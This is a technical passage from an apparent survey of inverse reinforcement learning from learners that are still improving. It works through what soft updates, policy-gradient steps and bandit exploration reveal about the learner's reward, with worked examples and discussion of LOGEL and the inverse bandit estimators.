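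ln π₃(a|s) = ln π₂(a|s) + γE[W(s')] + c(s),

where c(s) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-state task, W is 0.126 in X and 0.324 in Y. Switching leads from X to Y, so its log-odds rise by 0.5 × (0.324 − 0.126) = 0.099, from 0.25 to 0.349. The learner's actual second update gives the same number.

The reward doesn't appear in this formula. Anyone who knows two consecutive policies, the transition probabilities and the discount factor can compute all the later policies, so observing them adds no information about the reward.

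A learner that changed its discount factor partway through would reveal more about the reward than one with a fixed γ. If it used 0.5 for one update and 0.9 for the next, and the observer knew both values, the first update would determine the reward up to shaping with γ = 0.5 and the second up to shaping with γ = 0.9. In the two-state task, the only change that counts as shaping under both values is adding the same constant to all four rewards. The theorem by Cao and colleagues on agents with two different discount factors uses the same idea.

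#### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer who knows in advance that the reward depends on the state and not on the action may be able to rule out some shaped rewards. In Jacq and colleagues' approach, the observer looks for a state-only reward and a shaping function that together reproduce r̄. Relying on earlier work by Fu and colleagues, they conclude that this recovers the reward up to a constant in a deterministic environment.

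That conclusion needs a further condition on the task. If a learner moves around a chessboard and every move takes it to a square of the other color, then adding 1 to the reward on black squares and subtracting γ on white squares changes no soft update. This is potential shaping, with f equal to 1 on black squares and 0 on white ones. The reward still depends only on the state, but the change isn't a constant. Cao and colleagues use a similar construction in a proof about tasks with deadlines.

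The two-state task avoids this problem because the learner can stay where it is. The shaping term is the same for both actions in a state only if f(X) equals f(Y), and then the term is a constant. The observer could also tell that the assumption is false here, because every state-only reward in this task makes I_X and I_Y sum to zero, whereas the recovered values sum to −1.

### When the observer doesn't know the discount factor

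A second update becomes useful if the observer doesn't know γ. The first update can't help, because the inversion formula produces a reward for any γ from 0 up to 1, and each of these rewards explains the update perfectly. The observer can then use each fitted reward, with its own γ, to predict the second update. In the two-state task, the results are as follows, with α = 1 throughout:

| Assumed γ | I_X and I_Y fitted to first update | Predicted log-odds of switching in X after second update |
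|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 and −1.25 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 1 and −2 | 0.349 |
| 0.9 | 7 and −8 | 0.446 |

The learner's actual log-odds after the second update are 0.349. The predicted log-odds rise steadily with γ, so only γ = 0.5 matches this value, and it also gives the correct I_X and I_Y. This calculation covers one example.

If γ, the weight on future rewards, is 0, the learner optimizes only immediate rewards. These don't depend on its later actions, so its policy stops changing after one update. If the policy changes again at the second update, γ must be above 0, because only the expected value of the learner's future behavior has changed since the first. The size of the second change depends on γ.

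The differences are small, though. The predicted probability of switching in X is 0.586 for γ = 0.5, 0.592 for γ = 0.6 and 0.610 for γ = 0.9, so telling γ = 0.5 from γ = 0.6 requires estimates accurate to about half a percentage point.

#### More than one discount factor may fit

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models have a similar problem, since people's choices alone don't show how much they discount the future. They often look for something that changes a person's prospects without changing their current payoffs. If the person then chooses differently, the change must come from how they weigh the future. A second soft update similarly keeps the rewards fixed, while the learner's own improvement changes what it can expect in each state.

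*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that each restriction of this kind gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. It also shows that the equation can have more than one solution, contrary to common intuition, but always has finitely many.

The same is true of soft updates. If the second update changes the policy, at most S values of γ can fit it, where S is the number of states, because the formula for π₃ becomes a polynomial equation in γ of degree at most S. Both this bound and the example below are calculations.

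Suppose a learner with α = 1 must first choose between two doors. The left door leads straight to room A. The right door leads to a corridor, where nothing the learner does matters, and then to room C. In each room, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and both end the task. The learner's initial policy chooses between actions with equal probability everywhere.

After the first update, the learner favours the better action in both rooms, so being in either room is worth 0.12 more. Room A is one step from the first choice and room C is two steps away, so the second update raises the log-odds of choosing the left door by 0.12 × (γ − γ²). The policy doesn't change after that. But γ − γ² is 0.21 for both γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.7. Each value of γ has its own reward that fits the updates, and the observer can't tell the two values apart however long the learner continues.

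The second update sometimes contains no information about the discount factor γ. A learner that has already converged has zero divergence everywhere, which is consistent with every discount factor. The second update is also uninformative about γ if all actions in each state lead to the same next state, because the choice of action then has no effect on later rewards.

#### What researchers have proved about unknown discount factors

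There seems to be no published theorem on when successive soft updates determine the discount factor. The closest result, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024), concerns several experts who have finished learning. The paper assumes that they share one reward but have different discount factors, all unknown to the observer. In one of its examples, some intensive-care teams take patients off a ventilator more aggressively than others, which may reflect greater concern with immediate changes in the patient's condition.

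For any assumed set of discount factors, Yao and colleagues write the experts' soft-optimal policies as a system of linear equations. The unknowns are the rewards and each expert's state values. If the assumed discount factors are wrong, the system may have no solution, so the observer can reject them. But it may instead have a solution that is unique up to a constant but is not the true reward.

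They tested how often each outcome occurs in three small tasks, trying every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, only the true discount factors allowed any reward to fit. With two experts, in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors they tried allowed a different reward to fit. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

Counting equations and unknowns gives some reason for optimism about a single learner compared with several experts. Each additional expert brings another unknown discount factor and another set of unknown state values, whereas a learner keeps the same discount factor throughout. The learner's second update supplies another S × (A − 1) equations, where A is the number of actions. Once the observer has fitted a reward to the first update for each γ, the only unknown in these equations is γ. The two-door example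 shows that the extra equations are not always enough.

#### Prediction as a test of the model

Caliskan and colleagues suggest that an observer check its estimated reward by predicting the next update and comparing the prediction with what the learner does. With exact policies and a correct model of the learner, this check always succeeds, because every reward that fits the first update correctly predicts the second. If the prediction fails, the observer should doubt the model, since the discount factor, the transition probabilities or the assumed update rule may be wrong.

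Suppose, for example, that the learner in the two-state task uses soft value iteration. It starts with a guess of zero for every action value and plans one step further ahead with each update, without first working out the full value of its current policy. Its first update depends only on immediate rewards and gives log-odds of 0 for switching in X and 1 for staying in Y. An observer who assumed soft policy iteration would infer (0.5, −1.5) instead of (1, −2) and would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

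The second update shows that the observer was wrong to assume soft policy iteration. The observer's model predicts log-odds of 0.07 for switching in X, but the learner's actual log-odds are 0.31. Changing the assumed discount factor can't close the gap, since even a value close to 1 gives a prediction of only about 0.16. This calculation is also for the two-state task, and other learners could differ from the assumed rule in ways that are harder to detect.

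The learner may also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward's weight falls steeply at first and more slowly later, instead of by the same factor γ at each step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that a hyperbolic discounter's policy can leave the reward too ambiguous to predict what an agent with a constant γ and the same reward would do. The result applies to a single policy and doesn't settle whether the next update would reveal which kind of discounting the learner uses.

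### The scale of the reward and the temperature

Multiplying the reward and the temperature α by the same positive constant leaves the learner's behaviour unchanged at every update, because each new policy depends only on Q/α, where the constant cancels. The observer therefore can't learn the temperature by watching more updates.

In the inversion formula, α multiplies the whole right-hand side, and everything else comes from the policies, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. An observer who doesn't know α can therefore recover r/α up to shaping, but not r. In the two-state task, assuming α = 2 gives the pair (2, −4), and assuming α = 0.1 gives (0.1, −0.2). Both pairs fit every update perfectly, and they have the same signs and the same ratio, I_Y/I_X = −2.

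The formula for π₃ doesn't contain α, so an observer who knows neither γ nor α can still use the second update to test values of γ, and in the two-state task would find the correct one. But the prediction test can't detect a wrong temperature, because every value of α leads to the same prediction.

The observer still can't determine the reward's scale if the learner becomes less random over time. Suppose the temperature halves after each update, and the observer knows this but doesn't know the starting temperature. Multiplying the reward and every temperature by a positive constant c leaves all the policies unchanged.

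Whether the unknown temperature matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. In some experiments, Jacq and colleagues had the observer assume a temperature of 0.7 when the learner's was 0.3. With exact policies, this would make the recovered reward 7/3 times the true one, apart from shaping, without changing which policy earns the highest return. An observer who knows r/α can also predict what the learner would do if its temperature halved, because halving α has the same effect on behaviour as doubling r. But the observer can't compare the learner's reward with a quantity measured in other units, such as a price or the reward of another agent whose temperature is also unknown.

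## What do gradient steps reveal?

With soft policy iteration, an observer who sees only the converged policy can infer as much about the reward as one who watches every update. If the learner instead follows the gradient of its return without an entropy bonus, its final policy may give the observer only inequalities that the reward must satisfy, while a single exact step before convergence can identify the reward up to shaping. If the learner's policy has only a few adjustable parameters, later steps can also rule out rewards that the first step allowed.

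### A separate choice in every state

Suppose the learner keeps one number θ(s,a), called a logit, for each state and action, and makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(θ(s,a)). This is a tabular softmax policy. At each step the learner adjusts all its logits in the direction that raises the return J fastest:

new θ(s,a) = θ(s,a) + η ∂J/∂θ(s,a),

where η is the step size. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a known formula for this gradient:

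∂J/∂θ(s,a) = n(s) π(a|s) A(s,a).

Here A(s,a) is the advantage, and n(s) is the visit weight, the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. A logit therefore moves a lot if the learner often visits the state, often takes the action there, and does much better or worse with that action than on average.

An observer can invert this formula to recover the advantages from π₁ and π₂, the policies before and after the step. This is a calculation from the formula, not a published theorem. The log-ratio ln π₂(a|s) − ln π₁(a|s) equals the change in the logit minus a constant for the state. Advantages average to zero under π₁, so the logit changes in each state sum to zero. Subtracting the state's mean log-ratio therefore removes the constant, and dividing the result by η n(s) π₁(a|s) gives the advantage.

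Rearranging the definition of the advantage gives the reward:

r(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

The observer doesn't know V, but changing it only adds a shaping term to the reward. The simplest choice is V = 0, which makes the reward equal to the advantage. A learner with that reward would earn zero on average at every step under π₁, so all its state values would be zero and its advantages would match those observed.

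In the two-state task, suppose the learner always starts in X, begins with a uniform policy and takes one step with η = 1:

| State and action | Visit weight | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, stay | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.094 |
| X, switch | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| Y, stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.156 |
| Y, switch | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.625 | −0.156 |

The observer works from the last column back to the advantages and treats them as rewards:

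I_X = 0.125 − [−0.125 − 0.5 × 0.625]/0.5 = 1

I_Y = −0.625 − [0.625 + 0.5 × 0.125]/0.5 = −2

The visit weights depend on where the learner's runs begin, which didn't matter for soft policy iteration. An observer who thought half the runs began in Y would use a weight of 1 for both states and infer (0.875, −1.125) instead of (1, −2). If the learner can't reach a state, its logits there never change, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards there.

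Later exact gradient steps don't narrow the class of possible rewards further, because shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and so never affects the gradient.

#### The same learner at its end point

Mei and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind, with exact gradients and a suitable step size, approaches the highest possible return if every state has some chance of starting a run. After t steps, the shortfall is at most a constant divided by t. If some runs in the two-state task also began in Y, the learner would end up switching in X and staying in Y. An observer who saw only that end point would learn just the two inequalities for a hard-optimal policy, I_X ≥ 0 and I_Y ≤ −½I_X.

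The learner approaches this deterministic policy but never reaches it, so every exact step contains the full set of advantages. But a step can be tiny even when the learner could still improve a lot. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions have rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and the learner rarely takes the first. If its probabilities are 0.02, 0.48 and 0.50, the logits change by only about 0.020, −0.010 and −0.010 times η, although the learner is earning 4.02 and could earn 5. An observer who mistook these small changes for convergence to an optimal policy would conclude that all three actions were equally good. Dividing by the probabilities gives the right advantages, 0.98 for the first action and −0.02 for the others, but also multiplies any error in the first logit's change by 50.

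Mei and colleagues prove that a gradient learner with an entropy bonus converges to the soft-optimal policy, and does so much faster than one without the bonus. An observer who knows α, the weight on the bonus, can therefore learn about the reward from the end point instead of the steps.

#### An unknown step size

An observer who doesn't know the step size η can't recover the scale of the reward, however many steps they watch. Doubling the reward doubles every advantage, and halving η cancels the change, so both versions of the learner go through exactly the same policies. In the two-state task, an observer who assumed η = 2 would infer (0.5, −1). The signs and the ratio would still be right, because η is positive.

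An entropy bonus with a known temperature would make the reward's scale recoverable, because the observer knows the bonus's size in the same units as the reward. In a single choice between two options whose rewards differ by D, x is the learner's log-odds for the better option and p is its probability. With step size η and temperature α, one step changes x by 2ηp(1 − p)(D − αx). The observer knows p, so each step gives the value of η(D − αx). Between two steps, this value falls by ηα times the rise in x, which determines η because α is known. Either step then gives D. This is also a calculation.

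### Natural gradients

The plain gradient depends on how the learner stores its policy. A natural gradient corrects for this by measuring the size of a change by its effect on the action probabilities, not on the parameters. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the resulting update for a tabular softmax policy:

π₂(a|s) = π₁(a|s) exp(ηA(s,a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The paper writes η/(1 − γ) for the factor written here as η.) Taking logarithms gives the advantage up to a constant in each state, and the constant follows from the fact that advantages average to zero under π₁:

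ηA(s,a) = ln π₂(a|s) − ln π₁(a|s) + KL(π₁‖π₂).

The observer no longer needs the visit weights because the natural gradient, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) points out, doesn't depend on where runs begin. A simpler related rule in *Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent* (2024) multiplies each probability by 1 + ηA(s,a), so the observer needs only the plain ratio of the two policies.

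| Update rule | How the observer computes ηA(s,a) | Visit weights needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Log-ratio minus its mean over actions, divided by n(s)π₁(a\|s) | Yes |
| Natural gradient | Log-ratio plus KL(π₁‖π₂) | No |
| Softmax policy mirror ascent | π₂(a\|s)/π₁(a\|s) − 1 | No |

From a uniform policy, a natural-gradient step with η = 1 gives exactly the same new policy as soft policy iteration with α = 1. In the two-state task, both give log-odds of 0.25 for switching in X and 1.25 for staying in Y, and both inversion formulas give (1, −2). The policies differ after the next update. Soft policy iteration computes its new policy from scratch and reaches 0.349 for switching in X, while the natural-gradient learner adds to its existing preference and reaches 0.685.

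Confusing a plain gradient with a natural one is worse. An observer who applied the natural-gradient formula to the plain step in the earlier table would infer (0.44, −0.56), which has both the wrong size and the wrong ratio.

Very large steps make the advantages hard to estimate from a sample of actions. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that as η grows, the update approaches the greedy step of classical policy iteration. With η = 50 in the two-state task, the learner would stay in X about four times in a million after one update. The exact probability still determines the advantage, but an observer who had to estimate that probability from a few thousand actions would learn little more than which action was better.

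### Linear rewards and restricted policies

When a learner has only k adjustable parameters instead of a logit for every state and action, one step gives the observer only k numbers. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, keep the number of unknowns down as well, by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of q known features:

r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_qφ_q(s,a).

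The observer has to find the weights w. Let ψ(θ) be the feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy with parameters θ. The return is the sum of these totals weighted by w, J(θ) = w₁ψ₁(θ) + … + w_qψ_q(θ).

The gradient of the return is G(θ)w, where G(θ) is the Jacobian of the feature expectations. This is a table with one row for each policy parameter and one column for each feature, and each entry gives the rate at which that feature's total changes as the parameter increases. Writing G_t for the Jacobian at θ_t, the learner's update is

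θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η_t G_t w.

Ramponi and colleagues first suppose that the observer knows the parameters, the Jacobians and the step sizes. Everything in the update except w is then known, and the observer chooses the weights that best fit all m observed steps:

minimise Σ ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t − η_t G_t w‖² over w.

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting its derivative to zero gives the estimate

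ŵ = (Σ η_t² G_tᵀG_t)⁻¹ (Σ η_t G_tᵀ(θ_{t+1} − θ_t)),

where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns and both sums run over the observed steps. Ramponi and colleagues call their method LOGEL, short for "Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner".

LOGEL requires the learner to follow the gradient, but not to improve at every step. The equation still holds if a step is so large that it overshoots and lowers the return.

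#### When the weights are unique

With exact data, the true weights w fit every step perfectly. Different weights w + v fit just as well if G_t v = 0 at every observed step. To check for such weights, the observer can stack the Jacobians into a single matrix with mk rows and q columns. The weights are unique exactly when this matrix has full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. This requires at least q rows, but q rows may not be enough.

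Each new step adds rows, so the set of weights that fit can shrink but never grow. In the earlier example of a task with 1,000 states and 4 actions, shaping leaves 3,000 learnable numbers. If the features could represent any reward and the controller had 50 parameters, the observer would need at least 60 steps to determine all 3,000 numbers.

The published paper states the condition differently. Its Lemma 4.1 requires the inverse of Σ η_t²G_tᵀG_t to have full rank, which is circular, because the inverse exists only if the matrix has full rank. In the first version of the paper, Ramponi and colleagues instead required the sum Σ η_tG_t to have full rank. This is a different condition because, if the learner has a single parameter, the sum is a single row however many steps the observer sees, whereas the stacked table has a row for each step. The error bound in Ramponi and colleagues' Theorem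 4.1 in effect assumes the right condition, but for Jacobians estimated from data. Sampling noise can give the estimated table full column rank when the true one lacks it.

### How a later step can narrow the class

A worked example shows the difference between adding Jacobians and stacking them. A learner with one parameter, θ, chooses among three options, or arms, with rewards r₁ = 0, r₂ = 0.3 and r₃ = 0.9. It chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp(θx), where x is 0 for the first arm, 1 for the second and 2 for the third. Raising θ shifts probability towards the third arm, but the learner can't adjust the second arm's probability independently of the others.

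For this policy, the gradient is the sum of π(a)(x(a) − x̄)r(a) over the arms, where x̄ is the average of x under the policy. At θ = 0, all three probabilities are 1/3 and x̄ is 1, so the gradient is

(r₃ − r₁)/3 = 0.3.

The second arm's reward, r₂, does not affect the gradient step because that arm's x is exactly average. An observer who knows η learns that r₃ exceeds r₁ by 0.9 but learns nothing about r₂, which could be −100 or 100.

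With a step size of about 2.31, this first step takes the learner to θ = ln 2. The probabilities are now 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and x̄ is 10/7. The gradient becomes

(−10r₁ − 6r₂ + 16r₃)/49 ≈ 0.257.

This equation contains r₂. Combining it with the first implies that r₂ exceeds r₁ by 0.3, so the observer now knows all three rewards up to a common constant. With r₁ fixed at zero, the stacked table has one column for each of the two unknown rewards and two rows that aren't multiples of each other, so it has full column rank. Summing the same two Jacobians gives only one row, which can't determine two unknowns.

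The second step helps because the learner has moved to a point where the gradient weights the arms' rewards differently. If the learner barely moves, the second equation is almost the same as the first. With a step size of 0.1, it would only reach θ = 0.03, where the coefficient of r₂ is about −0.007, compared with −0.12 at θ = ln 2. Any error in the measured gradient would then be multiplied by about 150 in the estimate of r₂.

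The end point of this learner reveals much less. Its parameter keeps growing, and it ends up choosing the third arm almost every time. By then, a further rise in θ mainly moves probability from the second arm to the third, so the observer can infer that r₃ is at least r₂. The first arm could have any reward. It could even be the best of the three, if θ started high enough for the learner to climb towards the third arm.

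The earlier learner that can't tell X from Y also reveals more while it is moving. At its end point, p = 0.366, the gradient is zero, so the observer gets only the ratio I_Y = −2I_X. If the observer instead sees exact steps of known size taken at p = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the gradients are 1.083 and 0.531, and they give

2.44 I_X + 0.44 I_Y = 1.56

2.96 I_X + 0.96 I_Y = 1.04.

The only solution is (1, −2). The steps determine the scale, which the end point can't.

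Some restrictions on the policy leave the reward ambiguous no matter how many steps the observer sees. If a learner always had to choose the second and third arms equally often, its return would depend only on r₁ and the sum r₂ + r₃, so the observer could never determine r₂ and r₃ individually.

#### Recovering the return instead of the reward

An observer who doesn't know the transition probabilities or the features can still learn something from the steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers an observer who sees only a learner's successive parameters and computes each gradient as (θ_{t+1} − θ_t)/η. The "reward" to be recovered is a function of the parameters. For the learners described here, that function is the return J(θ).

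The observer can't choose where the learner evaluates its gradients, so it weights each gradient by how close to the point of interest it was evaluated. It then uses the weighted gradients to steer a random search of its own. *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which takes a similar approach with a loss in place of a reward, explains why this works. Under suitable conditions, the logarithm of how often the search visits a point eventually becomes proportional to minus the loss there, apart from a constant.

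From this, the observer learns which parameter settings the learner would prefer, but not which states or actions make them good. In the three-arm example, an observer who knows J only near θ = 0 knows that its slope there is 0.3, but several sets of arm rewards produce that slope. To predict what the learner would prefer in a different task, the observer would still have to infer the reward.

### Features that no step can separate

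LOGEL's rank condition fails permanently if some combination of the features amounts to potential shaping. Suppose there are numbers v₁ to v_q, not all zero, such that

v₁φ₁(s,a) + … + v_qφ_q(s,a) = f(s) − γE[f(s')]

for some function f. The discounted total of a shaping term is the same for every policy, so this combination of feature expectations is constant in θ, which means that G(θ)v = 0 at every θ. However many steps the observer stacks, the columns stay linearly dependent.

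Ramponi and colleagues' grid task contains a combination of this kind. Each of its five features is 1 inside its own area of the grid and 0 elsewhere. Exactly one feature is active at any moment, so the five always sum to 1. With their discount factor of 0.96, the feature expectations sum to 25 for every policy. The true weights are −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. Adding 5 to each gives 2, 4, 0, 12 and 5, and a learner with these weights would take the same gradient steps.

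This is the familiar freedom to add a constant to the reward. It disappears if runs can end early, since a bonus for every step then favours longer runs. In the grid task, however, reaching the green area doesn't end the run, because the learner goes back to the start and carries on.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) describes a similar rank condition for a player who responds to an opponent's fixed policy. That condition also fails when the features can represent a constant shift.

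When the table lacks full rank, Ramponi and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the size of the weights, which always gives a single answer. The penalty then determines which of the weights that fit the learner's behaviour are chosen. If the constant were the only ambiguity in the grid task, a very small penalty would lead to weights that sum to zero: −2.6, −0.6, −4.6, 7.4 and 0.4. These produce the same behaviour as the true weights in this task, but the last area appears mildly rewarding instead of neutral.

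#### Noisy steps can reveal what exact steps hide

Shaping has no effect on the exact gradient, but many learners estimate it from a few sampled runs. REINFORCE, a standard method of this kind, makes the actions just taken more or less likely according to the rewards that followed. In the three-arm task, a REINFORCE learner that pulls arm a changes θ by η(x(a) − x̄)r(a). At θ = 0, pulling the third arm raises θ by 0.9η. If all three rewards were higher by 1, the same pull would raise it by 1.9η.

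The average step is the same in both cases, because the extra movement after the third arm cancels the extra movement after the first. But another calculation for the three-arm task shows that an observer who sees which arm the learner pulled, the exact step and its size can work out that arm's reward, including the constant. The observer can't recover the constant if the learner first subtracts its average reward, a common way to reduce noise, because the subtraction removes the constant.

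### When the step sizes are unknown

Ramponi and colleagues also consider an observer who has to estimate the step sizes along with the reward. LOGEL then alternates between two least-squares problems. It fixes the step sizes and solves for w, then fixes w and finds the best size for each step:

η_t = max(ε, g_t · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t) / (g_t · g_t)), with g_t = G_t w.

The fraction is the multiple of the predicted gradient g_t that comes closest to the actual step, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the step size above zero. The formula is undefined if g_t is zero, which happens when the learner is at a stationary point.

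The constraint η_t ≥ ε does not fix the scale of the weights w. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing every step size by 10 gives the same fit, as long as the new step sizes are still at least ε, so the scale found depends on where the search starts. Ramponi and colleagues normalise the weights before comparing them with the true ones, which removes a difference in scale but not a constant shift. They assume that the best w is unique for given step sizes and that the best step sizes are unique for a given w, but this doesn't make the best pair unique.

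If each step can have its own unknown size, the observer learns only the direction of each step, which leaves more than the reward's scale undetermined. A step with k parameters gives k equations but adds one unknown, the step's size, so at most k − 1 equations constrain the reward. With a single parameter, no equations are left, and the observer learns only whether the gradient was positive or negative.

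The three-arm task shows how badly this can go. The true step size was 2.31 both times. Suppose the observer sets r₁ to zero and tries different step sizes:

| Assumed step sizes | r₂ | r₃ | Fit to both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.31 and 2.31 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Exact |
| 1 and 1 | 0.69 | 2.08 | Exact |
| 1 and 2 | 3.12 | 2.08 | Exact |

In the second row, only the scale is wrong. In the third row, the observer concludes that the second arm is best, although the learner is moving towards the third arm. LOGEL's alternation would stop at any row's answer if it started from that row's step sizes, because the fit is already perfect. An observer who knew that the two steps were the same size could rule out the third row, even without knowing that size.

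This problem is much less severe when the learner has many parameters. For the tabular learner in the two-state task, the direction of one step determines the ratio of I_X to I_Y, so an observer who doesn't know the step size can still recover both values up to a common scale factor.

### When the policy parameters are hidden

An observer who sees only states and actions has to estimate the policy parameters before measuring how they changed. When each policy comes with its own batch of trajectories, LOGEL uses behavioural cloning, which picks the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely. This works only if the observer knows the family of policies and different parameters produce different behaviour. Ramponi and colleagues considered fitting the parameters, step sizes and reward together, but rejected this as impractical because each policy depends on all the earlier gradients.

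In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) study a learner that may change its policy after every trajectory, which leaves too little data to clone each policy separately. They group consecutive trajectories into bundles, fit one policy to each bundle and treat the difference between consecutive fitted policies as the learner's update. They represent the reward with a neural network, so the observer doesn't have to choose features in advance.

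The method assumes that the learner uses REINFORCE and that the observer knows its step size and sees all the states and actions. The step size must also be small enough that the policies in a bundle are nearly the same. More precisely, the probabilities that consecutive policies give to any set of actions in a state may differ by at most a small fixed amount. For their theoretical guarantee on cloning, Sivakumar and colleagues also assume that the policies in a bundle are independent, though they acknowledge that this may not hold in practice because each policy is an update of the previous one.

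Neural networks add a further difficulty because different weights can produce the same policy. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, for example, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. The weights of two clones might therefore differ because of chance in the fitting rather than a change in the learner. Sivakumar and colleagues start each clone from the previous one and use only the weights of the last layer, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

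Their version of the update also multiplies the gradient for each action by the immediate reward, whereas standard REINFORCE uses the discounted total of the rewards that follow. The difference matters when an action leads to rewards later. In the two-state task, a standard REINFORCE learner learns to favour switching in X because of the rewards it can then get in Y. An observer who expected it to respond only to immediate rewards would conclude that the switch itself was rewarding.

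## What does exploration reveal about options the learner gives up?

A learner that follows exact soft updates or exact gradients can work out how good each action is, but one that starts out knowing nothing about the rewards has to try the actions and see what rewards they give.

Researchers study this kind of learning in the multi-armed bandit, a task with a single state. In each of T rounds, the learner pulls one of K arms, or actions. Each pull of arm a gives a random reward with mean r(a). The highest mean is r*, and the suboptimality gap of arm a is Δ(a) = r* − r(a). With only one state, potential shaping can only add the same constant to every reward, which leaves the gaps unchanged. An observer can therefore learn at most the gaps from behaviour that shaping doesn't change.

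Once a learner has converged on one arm, its choices reveal only that the other arms are worse. The same is true of any hard-optimal policy, which always takes the best action. An observer who wants to estimate how much worse the other arms are has to use the choices the learner made while it was still learning.

### The inverse bandit problem

In what Guo and colleagues call the "inverse bandit problem", an observer estimates every arm's mean reward from the sequence of pulls, without seeing the rewards. They assume the observer knows r*, the best arm's mean reward, which fixes the additive constant. Without r*, the observer can still estimate how far each arm's mean falls below the best arm's.

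The learners considered here have low regret. If n(a) is the number of times the learner pulls arm a, its expected regret is the sum of Δ(a)E[n(a)] over the arms. Regret is low if it grows more slowly than T, so the share of pulls that go to bad arms approaches zero.

Their first result limits every observer, whatever the learner's algorithm. It concerns arms that pay either 0 or 1, with means between 1/4 and 3/4. For any such task and any arm a other than the best, there is a second task, differing only in that arm's mean, such that in at least one of the two the observer's expected error about r(a) is at least

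(1/16) × min(1/√E[n(a)], 1).

An arm that the learner pulls 100 times on average therefore leaves an error of at least 0.006. The constant is conservative, but the square root matters more, since quartering the number of pulls doubles this lower bound.

The proof compares two tasks in which the arm's mean differs by a small amount d. Telling them apart takes roughly 1/d² pulls of that arm, because the other arms carry no information about it. After n pulls, the learner itself can't detect differences much smaller than 1/√n, so its actions can't depend on them. The same bound applies to an observer who sees all the rewards, as Guo and colleagues point out, because the learner tried the arm so rarely.

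### Reading a gap from the moment of giving up

Guo and colleagues show that, for two well-known families of learner, an observer who knows the algorithm can get close to the bound.

Successive elimination is the simpler of the two. The learner pulls each remaining arm once, updates its average reward for each, and repeats. After n pulls of each arm it gives every average a confidence width

C(n) = √(2 ln T / n),

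which measures how far the average might still be from the true mean. It drops an arm as soon as that arm's average falls 2C(n) or more below the best average.

The observer estimates the gap as 2C(n), twice the width at the arm's last pull. Just before that pull, the difference between the two averages was less than twice the width, and just after it, the difference was at least twice the width. A single pull changes the averages and the width very little, so the difference must be close to 2C(n). After many pulls the averages are also close to the true means, so their difference is close to the gap.

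For example, suppose T = 10,000 and the learner drops an arm after 295 pulls. The width is then √(18.42/295) = 0.25, and the observer estimates a gap of 0.5. An arm that lasted for 1,179 pulls would have an estimated gap of 0.25, because halving the gap quadruples the time needed to detect it. If the run ended with two arms still in play after 5,000 pulls each, the observer could conclude only that their gap was probably below about 0.12. (These figures, and the others below for a run of 10,000 rounds, are calculations.)

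#### Learners that never quite give up

In each round, an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and confidence width. A neglected arm keeps a large width, so the learner never eliminates it and returns to it now and then, even late in the run.

Here the observer looks for the last time the learner pulled arm a and later went back to the best arm, which the observer takes to be the one pulled most often. When the learner chose arm a, that arm had the higher sum, so the difference between the averages was at most the difference between the widths. When the learner returned to the best arm, the inequality had reversed. The two inequalities trap the difference between the averages, and the estimate is

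Δ̂(a) = C(n(a)) − C(n(best)),

with both counts taken at that last pull of arm a.

In a run of 10,000 rounds with a gap of 0.5 between two arms, a UCB learner would pull the worse arm about 62 times. The worse arm's confidence width is then 0.545 and the best arm's is 0.043, so the difference between the widths is 0.50, which matches the gap.

For both kinds of learner, Guo and colleagues prove that, in a long enough run, the expected error is at most a constant times

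√(ln(E[n(a)]√K) / E[n(a)]).

This matches the lower bound, apart from the logarithm. An observer who saw every reward and averaged them would also have an error of about 1/√n, so an observer who knows the algorithm loses little accuracy by not seeing the rewards.

Knowing the algorithm includes knowing the constants in the confidence widths. If the observer knows only the form of the widths, every estimated gap is wrong by the same factor, so the observer could still conclude that one arm is twice as far below the best as another. An unknown temperature or step size has a similar effect on the learners discussed earlier.

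### Better learners are harder to read

The more a learner wastes on bad arms, the more accurately an observer can estimate how bad they are. With two arms, regret is just the gap times the expected number of pulls of the worse arm. Substituting this into the bounds gives an error of order

√(Δ / regret),

again apart from a logarithm. No observer can do better than this order for any learner, and Guo and colleagues' estimators achieve it for elimination and UCB learners. Halving the error requires about four times the regret.

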